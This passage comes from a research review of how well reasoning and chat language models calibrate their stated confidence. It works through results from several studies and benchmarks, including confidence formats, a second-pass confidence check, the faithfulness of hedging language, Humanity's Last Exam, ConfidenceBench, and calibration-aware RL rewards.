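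The first stretch of thinking may also affect confidence differently from later ones. In Yoon and colleagues' cut traces, confidence fell slightly as the model considered alternatives. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, confidence rose from the lowest effort level, which already allowed some thinking. A model might become less sure while it looks for other answers and more sure once it has settled on one, but this is a guess. Lacombe and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same statements with thinking budgets from zero to very large, but they didn't measure its confidence in its own answers.

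### An experiment with random budgets

Researchers could test these ideas on an open hybrid model such as Qwen3-32B. They would ask it factual and reasoning questions, repeating each question ten times at each of several thinking budgets from zero to 32,000 tokens. They would record the actual length of each trace and require a usable answer and stated confidence every time, so that missing replies couldn't distort the comparison.

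The model should also state its confidence before it starts to think. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before thinking is about whether the model can solve the question, while confidence afterwards is about one particular answer. The two should still agree on average. If a calibrated model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, it might state 60% beforehand, then 90% after half of its attempts and 30% after the other half, which averages 60%. Good thinking makes confidence vary between attempts without raising its average above the model's success rate.

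This gives a direct test for unearned confidence. Researchers could select pairs of attempts at the same question in which the model gave the same answer with a small and a large budget. Accuracy is then identical by design, and the explanations predict different changes in confidence:

| Effect of the larger budget | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking makes the model surer of everything | rises | rises by about as much |
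| Thinking helps the model judge its answer | rises | falls |
| Thinking adds nothing new | no change | no change |

The researchers should separately analyse answers that started with 90% confidence or more, because their confidence has little room to rise. They could also test for lock-in by measuring how often the model abandons its first answer. If it rarely does so and its confidence keeps rising whether that answer is right or wrong, this would support the account by Hiremath and Hiremath, which currently lacks support.

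## How the way of asking changes the comparison

The same model can look fairly well calibrated or badly overconfident depending on how researchers ask for its confidence. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the chat model GLM-4 when they chose from labelled bins, but a higher one when they gave a bare probability. When Yoon and colleagues offered the same phrases without the probabilities, GLM-Z1's lead was larger, with an ECE of 0.143 against GLM-4's 0.222. When the models pick a phrase, this pair therefore supports the claim that reasoning models are better calibrated, but it contradicts that claim when they write a number.

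### Common ways of asking

Suppose the question is which river flows through Budapest. These are the main ways of asking, with invented replies:

| Way of asking | Example reply | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten labelled bins | Danube. Highly likely (counts as 85%) | Yoon and colleagues, main results |
| Phrases without probabilities | Danube. Highly likely | Yoon and colleagues, appendix |
| Probability from 0 to 1 | Danube, 0.9 | Yoon and colleagues, appendix |
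| Number from 0 to 100 | Danube, 90 | Mei and colleagues; Zeng and colleagues |
| Second turn | "Danube" first; "90%" after a separate request | Zeng and colleagues; Yoon and colleagues, for chat models |
| Several guesses | Danube 85%, Tisza 10%, Sava 3%. Final answer: Danube, 85% | Mei and colleagues; Yoon and colleagues, for chat models |
| Confidence at every step | Budapest is in Hungary, 99%. Its river is the Danube, 95%. Final answer: Danube, 94% | Mei and colleagues; Yoon and colleagues, for chat models |

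Some of these formats limit the confidence a model can state. When a model chooses from bins, its confidence counts as 95% at most, while a model that writes a number can give 100%. When a model gives several guesses, only one can be right, so the percentages should add up to no more than 100. For example, a model that gives the Tisza 20% can't consistently give the Danube 95%.

### Bins, phrases and bare probabilities

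Yoon and colleagues tested matched pairs of models with three of these formats. The next table shows the reasoning model's lead over its chat counterpart, with a minus sign where the chat model did better. It omits Qwen3's results with bins because of the repeated row in the main tables.

| Dataset | Pair | ECE lead: bins | ECE lead: phrases | ECE lead: probability | AUROC lead: bins | AUROC lead: phrases | AUROC lead: probability |
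|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | R1-Distill-Qwen, Qwen2.5 | 0.087 | 0.040 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.071 |
| | GLM-Z1, GLM-4 | 0.055 | −0.003 | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.050 |
| | EXAONE-Deep, EXAONE-3.5 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.045 | 0.153 |
| | Qwen3, thinking on and off | – | 0.090 | 0.069 | – | 0.105 | 0.069 |
| NonambigQA | R1-Distill-Qwen, Qwen2.5 | 0.102 | 0.040 | −0.006 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.098 |
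| | GLM-Z1, GLM-4 | 0.037 | 0.079 | −0.089 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.082 |
| | EXAONE-Deep, EXAONE-3.5 | 0.014 | −0.007 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.039 | 0.149 |
| | Qwen3, thinking on and off | – | 0.124 | −0.001 | – | 0.110 | 0.066 |

The reasoning model has the higher AUROC in all 22 comparisons, but the chat model has the lower ECE in five. Two of those five contradict the paper's claim that reasoning models do better on every score when given only phrases, though both differences are tiny. The bare-probability results on NonambigQA are a larger problem for the paper's main claim, because three of the four reasoning models no longer have the lower ECE there.

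R1-Distill-Qwen stated much higher confidence when asked for a bare probability than when asked to choose a confidence bin. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on NonambigQA rose from about 69% with bins to about 86% with a bare probability. Counting each bin as its midpoint can shift the average by at most 5 percentage points, so most of the roughly 17-point rise must come from the model choosing higher values.

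However, asking for a bare probability instead of a bin also raised AUROC for R1-Distill-Qwen, GLM-Z1 and EXAONE-Deep on both datasets. Their stated probabilities were too high but separated right answers from wrong ones better than the bins had. A finer scale may help a model that can distinguish several levels of uncertainty.

Yoon and colleagues call the bare probability inadequate for measuring confidence and cite earlier work that also found continuous numbers less suitable. That is a fair reason to prefer bins in practice, but not to dismiss the result. Mei and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both found overconfidence when they asked for plain numbers, so this check comes closest to their conditions.

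### Extra help for one side

Yoon and colleagues added a sentence to make R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 assess their confidence. This gave the three models a second round of generation that the chat models didn't get. Without the added sentence, only four of 100 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen contained an explicit confidence assessment.

The extra round of assessment can't explain much of R1-Distill-Qwen's lead, since removing it changed the model's ECE by at most 0.021. EXAONE-Deep assessed its confidence without being forced and also had a small lead. The researchers did not repeat the test for OR1-Preview or GLM-Z1.

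To even things up, Yoon and colleagues tried three other prompts on the chat models. One asked for the solution in the first turn and the confidence in a second. Another asked for four guesses with a confidence for each and took the most confident guess as the answer. The last divided the work into four steps with a confidence after each. These are the ECE values on NonambigQA:

| Chat model | One turn | Two turns | Four guesses | Four steps | Reasoning counterpart, one turn |
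|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.297 | 0.309 | 0.327 | 0.278 | 0.195 |
| GLM-4 | 0.246 | 0.338 | 0.319 | 0.228 | 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | 0.302 | 0.326 | 0.372 | 0.269 | 0.288 |

All three models did better when asked for four steps and worse when asked for four guesses. The second result is surprising because Tian and colleagues had found that asking for several guesses sometimes greatly improved ChatGPT's calibration.

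The researchers report that the reasoning models still consistently did better, which is nearly right. EXAONE-3.5-Instruct had a slightly better ECE and Brier score than EXAONE-Deep on NonambigQA with four steps, and a slightly higher AUROC on TriviaQA with four guesses.

Across these three pairs and both datasets, the reasoning models' average lead in ECE was 0.054 with the standard prompt. If each chat model used its best prompt on each dataset, the lead would shrink by about a third, to 0.036. This calculation favours the chat models, because their prompts are chosen after the results are known, while the reasoning models keep a single prompt.

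The two-turn prompt also doesn't exactly match what the reasoning models received. The reasoning models continued their own thinking after the added sentence, while the chat models responded to a new message. A closer control would add the same sentence to the end of a chat model's own step-by-step answer.

### Whether chat models are more sensitive to the prompt

Mei and colleagues found that their four prompts made little difference on average, so they conclude that prompt engineering is much less effective with reasoning models than with chat models. This is plausible, because a model that already reasons at length gains little from an instruction to work step by step. But the comparison relies on earlier studies of chat models, which used different questions.

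The average also combines opposite effects. Asking for five guesses lowered calibration error for o3-mini, R1 and Gemini, but made Claude less accurate and worse calibrated. Claude's lead over the other models shrank as a result.

The prompts may also have differed less than their names imply. The sample prompt for SimpleQA contains an instruction to analyse step by step, followed immediately by an instruction to give only the final answer and a number. It also uses 80% as its example confidence, which could have led the models to give high values under all four prompts.

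The four prompts told the model to work in different ways, but all asked for a number from 0 to 100. Yoon and colleagues varied the answer scale, and this affected the reasoning models more than the chat models. Changing from bins to a bare probability raised ECE by an average of 0.09 for R1-Distill-Qwen, GLM-Z1 and EXAONE-Deep, compared with 0.04 for their chat counterparts.

The timing of the confidence request also mattered more for a reasoning model. One of Zeng and colleagues' three prompts asked for confidence in a second turn, which sharply raised R1's ECE on SimpleQA but hardly changed V3's. One possible reason is that software for reasoning models often deletes the thinking trace before the next turn. If that happened here, R1 had to rate its answer without seeing the doubts it had written earlier.

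Chat models seem to respond more to instructions about how to think, while the confidence scale and the timing of the question can matter more for reasoning models. It would therefore be wrong to call chat models more sensitive to the prompt in general. A study that uses only one format can easily overstate or understate the gap in calibration.

### A second pass that looks for flaws

Mei and colleagues also tested whether a model could correct its confidence by checking its reasoning, a method they call introspective uncertainty quantification. A model first answers a question and states its confidence. A second instance of the same model, with no memory of the first session, then reads the reasoning and states how confident it is in the original answer, which it is not allowed to change.

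The researchers ran this on GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA with o3-mini, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They left out Gemini because it did not sufficiently support analysis of its traces. The instruction for the fresh instance had three variants, and the table gives the change in ECE averaged over the three models:

| Variant | Instruction | GPQA | StrategyQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | think about the reasoning and state a confidence | lower | lower | higher |
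| Medium | identify flaws in the reasoning, then state a confidence | lower | lower | lower |
| High | as in Medium, but without seeing the first confidence | lower | slightly higher | lower |

Low made expected calibration error (ECE) slightly worse overall, and the models moved some answers into the 85–100% confidence range. Medium and High improved ECE, most of all on SimpleQA.

The averages combine improvements for o3-mini and R1 with results for Claude, whose calibration got much worse on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. The share of Claude's answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled. Mei and colleagues can only suggest that something in Claude's closed implementation may be responsible.

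The paper's appendix shows the results for three questions across all the variants. Every model got the chemistry question and the question about the Pakistani minister wrong, but correctly answered that the star Sirius belongs to a constellation named after an animal.

| Question | Model | First confidence | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (wrong) | o3-mini | 95 | 95 | 75 | 80 |
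| | DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Minister (wrong) | o3-mini | 70 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Sirius (right) | o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95 | 95 | 95 | 100 |

o3-mini behaved as one would hope, losing confidence in its wrong answers and keeping it in the right one. But it did not find its mistake in the chemistry problem. Under Medium it complained that the reasoning lacked detail, which is true of many correct solutions as well. R1 did find a real error under High, but that error had no effect on its answer, and R1 missed the one that did.

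A lower ECE is weak evidence that the model detects mistakes on its second pass. Suppose a model gets 40% of the questions right and states 90% confidence every time. If asking it to find flaws makes it state 70% every time instead, its ECE falls from 0.50 to 0.30, but its confidence still does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Mei and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would distinguish a general loss of confidence from useful criticism.

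The High variant has a further problem. On the question about the minister, Claude objected that the first model had given no specific month and no answer in the required format. The first model's original reply did contain an answer, "March 2019", in the same brackets as its confidence of 40. Removing the confidence appears to have removed the answer too, so Claude's drop to 10% may partly reflect a missing answer. If this happened throughout, the High results don't measure quite the same thing as the others.

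No chat model went through the second pass, so its effect on the gap between the two types is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Yoon and colleagues' two-turn prompt, which mostly made chat models worse. That prompt asked for a thorough assessment rather than for flaws, so it resembles Low, which did not help the reasoning models on average either.

### Confidence expressed in ordinary language

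Most users never ask for a number. They judge a model's confidence from its wording, such as "this must be" or "I think it might be". Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, examined whether this wording matches the model's internal confidence. They split each reasoning trace into steps and scored each step $s_i$ with

$$F(s_i) = 1 - |D(s_i) - C(s_i)|.$$

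Here $D$ is decisiveness, or how certain the wording sounds from 0 to 1, and $C$ is an estimate of internal confidence on the same scale. A step worded "it's probably Denmark" might have a decisiveness of 0.69. If the internal confidence is 0.90, the step scores 0.79. A score of 1 means the wording and internal confidence match exactly, which the researchers call faithful calibration.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how decisive the responses were. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.88 for short answers with hedging phrases, but only at 0.63 for longer texts.

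To get a score for a whole dataset, the researchers average the steps in each trace and sort the traces by internal confidence into groups of equal size. They then average the groups, giving more weight to those that span a wider range of confidence. Without this weighting, a model that is nearly always confident could score well even if its wording was poor in the few cases where it was unsure.

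To study the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reasoning versions of the same models. Another team had fine-tuned these on SYNTHETIC-1, a collection of two million traces written by DeepSeek-R1. The table uses two estimates of internal confidence, RCC and DeepConf, which both draw on token probabilities:

| Model | Test | Decisiveness | RCC confidence | DeepConf confidence | Faithfulness, RCC | Faithfulness, DeepConf |
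|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, chat | AIME | 0.793 | 0.882 | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.781 |
| Llama, reasoning | AIME | 0.634 | 0.881 | 0.842 | 0.694 | 0.664 |
| Llama, chat | SuperGPQA | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.739 | 0.821 | 0.797 |
| Llama, reasoning | SuperGPQA | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.787 | 0.529 | 0.602 |
| Qwen, chat | AIME | 0.974 | 0.943 | 0.964 | 0.914 | 0.900 |
| Qwen, reasoning | AIME | 0.750 | 0.927 | 0.874 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
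| Qwen, chat | SuperGPQA | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.909 | 0.884 | 0.854 |
| Qwen, reasoning | SuperGPQA | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.822 | 0.642 | 0.682 |

Faithfulness fell in all eight comparisons, by 0.12 to 0.29. The reasoning versions hesitated and corrected themselves much more, but their internal confidence stayed high. Gani and colleagues conclude that reasoning training made the models' language less faithful here, and that it does not by itself make a model's language more faithful.

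The result is specific to distillation, since these versions had no reasoning RL. Even distillation doesn't always have this effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 0.785, while Qwen3-8B, built on the same base model, scored 0.546. In that case, the distilled model sounded more decisive than Qwen3-8B but was internally less confident.

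### Faithful wording can still be wrong

A model's wording can match its internal confidence without matching its accuracy. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 90% in every answer but gets only 40% right. Wording that always conveys 90% confidence is perfectly faithful but overconfident by 50 percentage points. Lowering the conveyed confidence to 50% reduces faithfulness to 0.60 but cuts the overconfidence to 10 points.

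Something similar may be true of QwQ. On Humanity's Last Exam, it had an accuracy of 11%, a decisiveness of 0.545 and an RCC confidence of 0.820. More decisive wording would have made QwQ more faithful by this measure, but it would also have widened the gap between its decisiveness and its accuracy. The comparison is rough because decisiveness is averaged over all the steps in a trace, while accuracy is based on the final answer.

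The study therefore doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues. The extra hedging that lowers faithfulness may well bring a model's language closer to its true success rate, and removing hedges from R1-Distill-Qwen's traces made its stated confidence too high. Gani and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the matched pairs, so we can't tell from their results whether the reasoning versions' hedging was justified.

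### Three estimates of internal confidence

The result also depends on what counts as internal confidence. Gani and colleagues used three estimates:

- RCC starts from the probability of each token the model wrote. It uses hidden states to select the tokens most closely linked to the previous step, then blends the result with the confidence of earlier steps.
- DeepConf looks at the five most probable tokens at each position. If one of them takes nearly all the probability, the confidence is high.
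- Sampling consistency has the model rewrite a step ten times from the same starting point. The confidence is the share of versions that agree with the original step.

None of these is the model's estimate of its chance of being right. A model can assign high token probabilities to a step that expresses doubt, such as "wait, maybe it's Sweden". RCC and DeepConf would then classify the hedging as unfaithful.

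DeepConf's scale also depends on an arbitrary constant. Its raw score has no upper limit, so the researchers divide it by 8, chosen from the range in early runs, and cap the result at 1. For the Llama pair on AIME, average decisiveness and average confidence then differed by 0.018 in the chat version and 0.208 in the reasoning version. Dividing by 10 instead would change these gaps to about 0.17 and 0.04, ignoring the capped scores. The reasoning version would then look more faithful, and the same rough calculation reverses the other three DeepConf comparisons. The RCC results don't depend on this constant, so they are better evidence for the decline.

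The confidence estimates differ even for a single trace. When QwQ was asked whether a sentence from a court ruling overturned an earlier decision, its wording had an average decisiveness of 0.565. Its estimated confidence was 0.676 with DeepConf, 0.726 with RCC and 0.880 with sampling consistency, and the faithfulness scores ranged from 0.870 down to 0.615. Across the main experiments, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scores as more faithful than QwQ with DeepConf and RCC, but slightly less faithful with sampling consistency.

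Sampling consistency can also give a simple mistake a high confidence score. In one story, someone moved a logbook without a character's knowledge, and the models had to say where he would look for it. QwQ wrongly named the new location in three steps, with a sampling confidence of 1.00. The DeepSeek model took 147 steps to reach the right answer, and its confidence was 0.535. QwQ's mistake was easy to reproduce, while the longer chain of reasoning could have continued in many ways.

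Asking the models for more honest language barely changed their average faithfulness under any of the three estimates. One prompt told them to express their confidence based only on their own perception. Another added a list of phrases with a probability for each, such as 0.92 for "almost certain". *MetaFaith* (2025) had found that this approach worked for chat models. The prompts sometimes improved accuracy. With the list of phrases, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME rose from 62.8% to 77.2%, while its faithfulness changed by less than 0.01 on each estimate.

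## Whether the findings hold for commercial and newer models

Most of the matched comparisons from 2025 used open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The models most people use are larger and closed, and developers replace them every few months. Mei and colleagues tested commercial reasoning models and found Claude 3.7 Sonnet the best calibrated, but they did not include chat models for comparison. Later benchmarks cover newer commercial models, though few separate the effect of thinking from other differences between products.

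### Model size

Yoon and colleagues found that the gap in Brier score between reasoning and chat models on NonambigQA widened with model size. If the trend continued, commercial reasoning models would have a larger advantage over chat models than the 32-billion-parameter reasoning models in the main results did.

The result is a relative change on one dataset. Suppose a small chat model has a Brier score of 0.40 and its reasoning counterpart 0.36, while a larger pair scores 0.30 and 0.26. The absolute difference is 0.04 both times, but the relative improvement grows from 10% to 13% because the larger chat model started from a better score. Better answers could also explain part of a widening gap.

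Chat models become better calibrated with size too. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), a set of short factual questions in Chinese, tested four Qwen2.5 chat models from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the stated confidence of each was better calibrated than that of the next smaller one. All the models tested were still overconfident whenever they stated more than 50%. A large reasoning model therefore has to improve on a better-calibrated chat model than a small one does. The main matched evidence at a much larger scale is Zeng and colleagues' comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, in which R1's advantage on factual questions depended on the prompt.

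### OpenAI's first reasoning models

OpenAI published stated-confidence results for its own reasoning models before any of the 2025 studies. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA and asked four OpenAI models for a best guess and their percentage confidence in it. All four overstated their confidence. The reasoning model o1-preview was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini, and the chat model GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini. The paper presents the calibration curves as a chart and does not rank o1-preview against GPT-4o on stated confidence, so it does not directly report the comparison between reasoning and chat models.

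Confidence can also be measured by asking a model the same question 100 times and taking the share of responses that give the most frequent answer. On this measure, o1-preview was the best calibrated of the four models. Its share roughly matched its accuracy, even though the percentages it stated were too high.

The same paper gives a reason not to generalise from small distilled models. Those models almost never said "I don't know", but OpenAI's reasoning models said it more often than its chat models:

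| Model | Type | Correct | Not attempted | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | chat | 38.2% | 1.0% | 38.0% |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 42.7% | 9.2% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | chat | 8.6% | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| o1-mini | reasoning | 8.1% | 28.5% | 11.3% |

The two small models had similarly little knowledge, but o1-mini declined more than a quarter of the questions and GPT-4o mini declined almost none. Reasoning training therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to guess. But the table can't establish that it made the models more cautious, because OpenAI may have trained them to decline questions at some other stage.

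### Humanity's Last Exam

The most widely quoted calibration figures for commercial models come from a test built to be too hard for them. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected 2,500 expert questions and asked each model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They report the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

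$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never smaller than an ECE calculated with the same bins. Average confidence can therefore be no higher than accuracy plus the RMS error. The table shows the results on text-only questions, which every model could attempt, with that limit in the last column:

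| Model | Type | Accuracy | RMS error | Limit on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | chat | 2.3% | 88 | 90% |
| Grok 2 | chat | 3.2% | 89 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | chat | 4.3% | 83 | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | chat | 4.6% | 87 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | reasoning | 6.6% | 82 | 89% |
| o1 | reasoning | 7.8% | 84 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 8.5% | 73 | 82% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | reasoning | 13.4% | 80 | 93% |

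On average, the reasoning models' error is 7 points lower than the chat models', mostly because their accuracy is 5.5 points higher. o1's error is 4 points lower than GPT-4o's, but its accuracy is 5.5 points higher, so it was probably no less confident. Only R1 seems to have stated clearly lower confidence than the chat models.

At such low accuracy, the calibration error is close to the average stated confidence. A model that states 90% confidence on every question has an error of 88 percentage points at 2% accuracy and 35 at 55%. However, low accuracy does not always produce a high error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero. The models in the table could have had low errors if they had stated low confidence.

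The way questions were selected lowered accuracy more for some models than for others. Contributors could submit a text question with an exact answer only if GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview all failed it. R1, o3-mini, Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking were not used in this filter, so R1 and o3-mini had an advantage in accuracy over the models that were. The scoring program also recorded a confidence of 100% whenever a reply stated none, which would exaggerate the overconfidence of a model that often left it out. GPT-4o answered only about 50 of the text questions correctly, so the test provides little evidence on whether its confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

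Newer models have far lower calibration errors, but higher accuracy could explain much of the improvement. In August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50. In September 2026, the top entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the same exam had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. That entry's average confidence could have been as high as 94%, almost the same as the upper limit for o3-mini in early 2025.

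Accuracy does not fully explain the differences in calibration error on the 2026 leaderboard. Two other models each answered about 46.5% of the questions correctly, but one had a calibration error of 20 and the other 51. The first model's average confidence was at most about 67%, while the second's could have been as high as 97%. Some current models evidently lower their confidence on very hard questions much more than others of equal accuracy do. The leaderboard lists no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent addition with an accuracy of 46.1%.

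Faulty questions inflate these errors as well. If the official answer is wrong, a model that is right and sure of it counts as overconfident. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected the dataset and tested newer reasoning models on the original and revised versions:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Error, original | Accuracy, revised | Error, revised |
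|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 45 | 43.3% | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 56 | 36.4% | 46 |

Both errors fell by about as much as accuracy rose, so the models' stated confidence probably changed little. About a fifth of the models' apparent miscalibration came from the test.

### Thinking on and off in a commercial model

The cleanest test would be to ask a commercial model that can run with thinking on or off, such as Claude, the same questions in both modes and compare its stated confidence with its accuracy in each mode. We found no published test of this kind for Claude or any other commercial model.

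Several studies partly address this question. Lacombe and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking, but asked it to guess climate experts' confidence. Mei and colleagues varied Claude's thinking budget but never switched thinking off. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined how stated confidence relates to whether a model follows a document that conflicts with its own knowledge, not whether its confidence matches its accuracy. GPT-5's results on ConfidenceBench are the best evidence on reasoning effort in a current commercial model.

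### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench appeared in July 2026. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that developers can't train on them. There are 50 in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole and turns the mug over.
- High-precision mathematics, where one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
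- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter novel.
- Unknowable questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

Each of 15 commercial models answered every question three times. A model that guessed at random and stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 scored worse, although all five got more than half the questions right.

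To allow for differences in accuracy, the table adds the Brier score that each model would have had by always stating its own overall accuracy. The last column shows how much better the model's actual confidence did:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
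| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.062 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.062 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.047 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.041 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 | −0.001 |
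| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview share the best Brier score. Gemini gave more correct answers, while Claude's stated confidence contributed more to its score. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better if it had stated 55% confidence in every answer.

Stated confidence can also improve sharply between versions of a model. Claude Opus 4.6 was only 1.5 points more accurate than Opus 4.5 but had half the ECE. However, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models in the test.

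GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. All three settings use the same underlying model. Higher accuracy explains about 0.009 of the initial 0.024 improvement, so better confidence estimates probably account for the rest. But the scores at low effort varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.016, and ECE hardly changed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that reasoning effort predicts calibration quality, but one model and 200 questions are limited evidence for that claim. The low setting still includes thinking, so the result doesn't compare thinking with no thinking. The paper doesn't report thinking settings for Claude or Gemini.

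All three runs used the same 200 questions, so the variation between runs understates how much the scores depend on the choice of questions. With so few questions, the standard error of a Brier score of 0.103 could be as large as 0.02, which would be enough to make the order of the top few models uncertain.

A model can earn much of a good score by recognising the type of question. The human tester got 88% of the mathematics questions right, 92% of the spatial ones, 56% of the word lookups and 28% of the unknowable ones. Someone with those success rates who stated each category's rate as their confidence for every question in it would have a Brier score of 0.157, compared with 0.224 for stating 66% throughout. A model can likewise learn that some questions are unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk, without being able to tell which of its calculations went wrong.

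The human baseline is weak because it comes from one volunteer, who answered all the questions in a single session with internet access and one minute per question. Two models beat this volunteer by 0.002, but that result can't be generalized to people as a whole. The published figures are also inconsistent, since the four category results average 66% but the overall accuracy is given as 70.5%.

The most surprising finding, given Mei and colleagues' results, is underconfidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence but were right far more often than that. The answer options may have hinted at the correct answer, or the questions may have been less unknowable than intended, and outsiders can't check because the question set is private. The prompt may also have contributed, since it defined 25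 as a guess among four options. Underconfidence is usually safer than overconfidence, but a user who checks every answer below some confidence threshold will check many that were right.

Other evidence on commercial models is mixed. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 19 language models with the probabilities from Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option directly. Jev had a lower ECE than 16 of them and a higher ECE than the other three, all frontier Claude models. However, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* found that Claude's confidence followed the framing of the instructions. When the prompt told Claude to ignore a document and use its own knowledge, its confidence still tracked the document.

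Small changes to a prompt's wording seem to matter less. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet rated their answers to 100 questions under two similar prompts, and the ratings from the two prompts correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. Both prompts asked for a number between 0 and 1, so the test does not cover the switch from bins to numbers, which had a large effect on open models. The ratings could also correlate this highly if one prompt produced higher confidence overall.

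### What the reward teaches a model to state

Recent open models still state high confidence almost all the time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a set of training problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and confidence was concentrated on the same few high values even when the models were wrong.

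The usual reward in reasoning RL ignores stated confidence, so it does nothing to correct this. A method called RLCR subtracts the squared error of the confidence. With $z$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $p$ for the chance of being correct and $c$ for the stated confidence, the reward becomes

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

with the expected value

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)\,c^2.$$

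The squared error is a proper scoring rule, so the average reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the chance of being right $p$. The average reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model is still rewarded for accuracy. A model with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.16 on average if it states 40%, and about −0.14 if it states 95%.

Training Qwen3-8B with this reward lowered its ECE but did not improve its AUROC. The model shifted its stated confidence among a few common values, which brought average confidence closer to accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a harder test, than on Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

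The reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. In the researchers' simplified analysis, the model chooses among a fixed set of confidence values. If it states value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push that training gives to that value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average over all values. A value that the model rarely states gets a weak push even if it is the right one.

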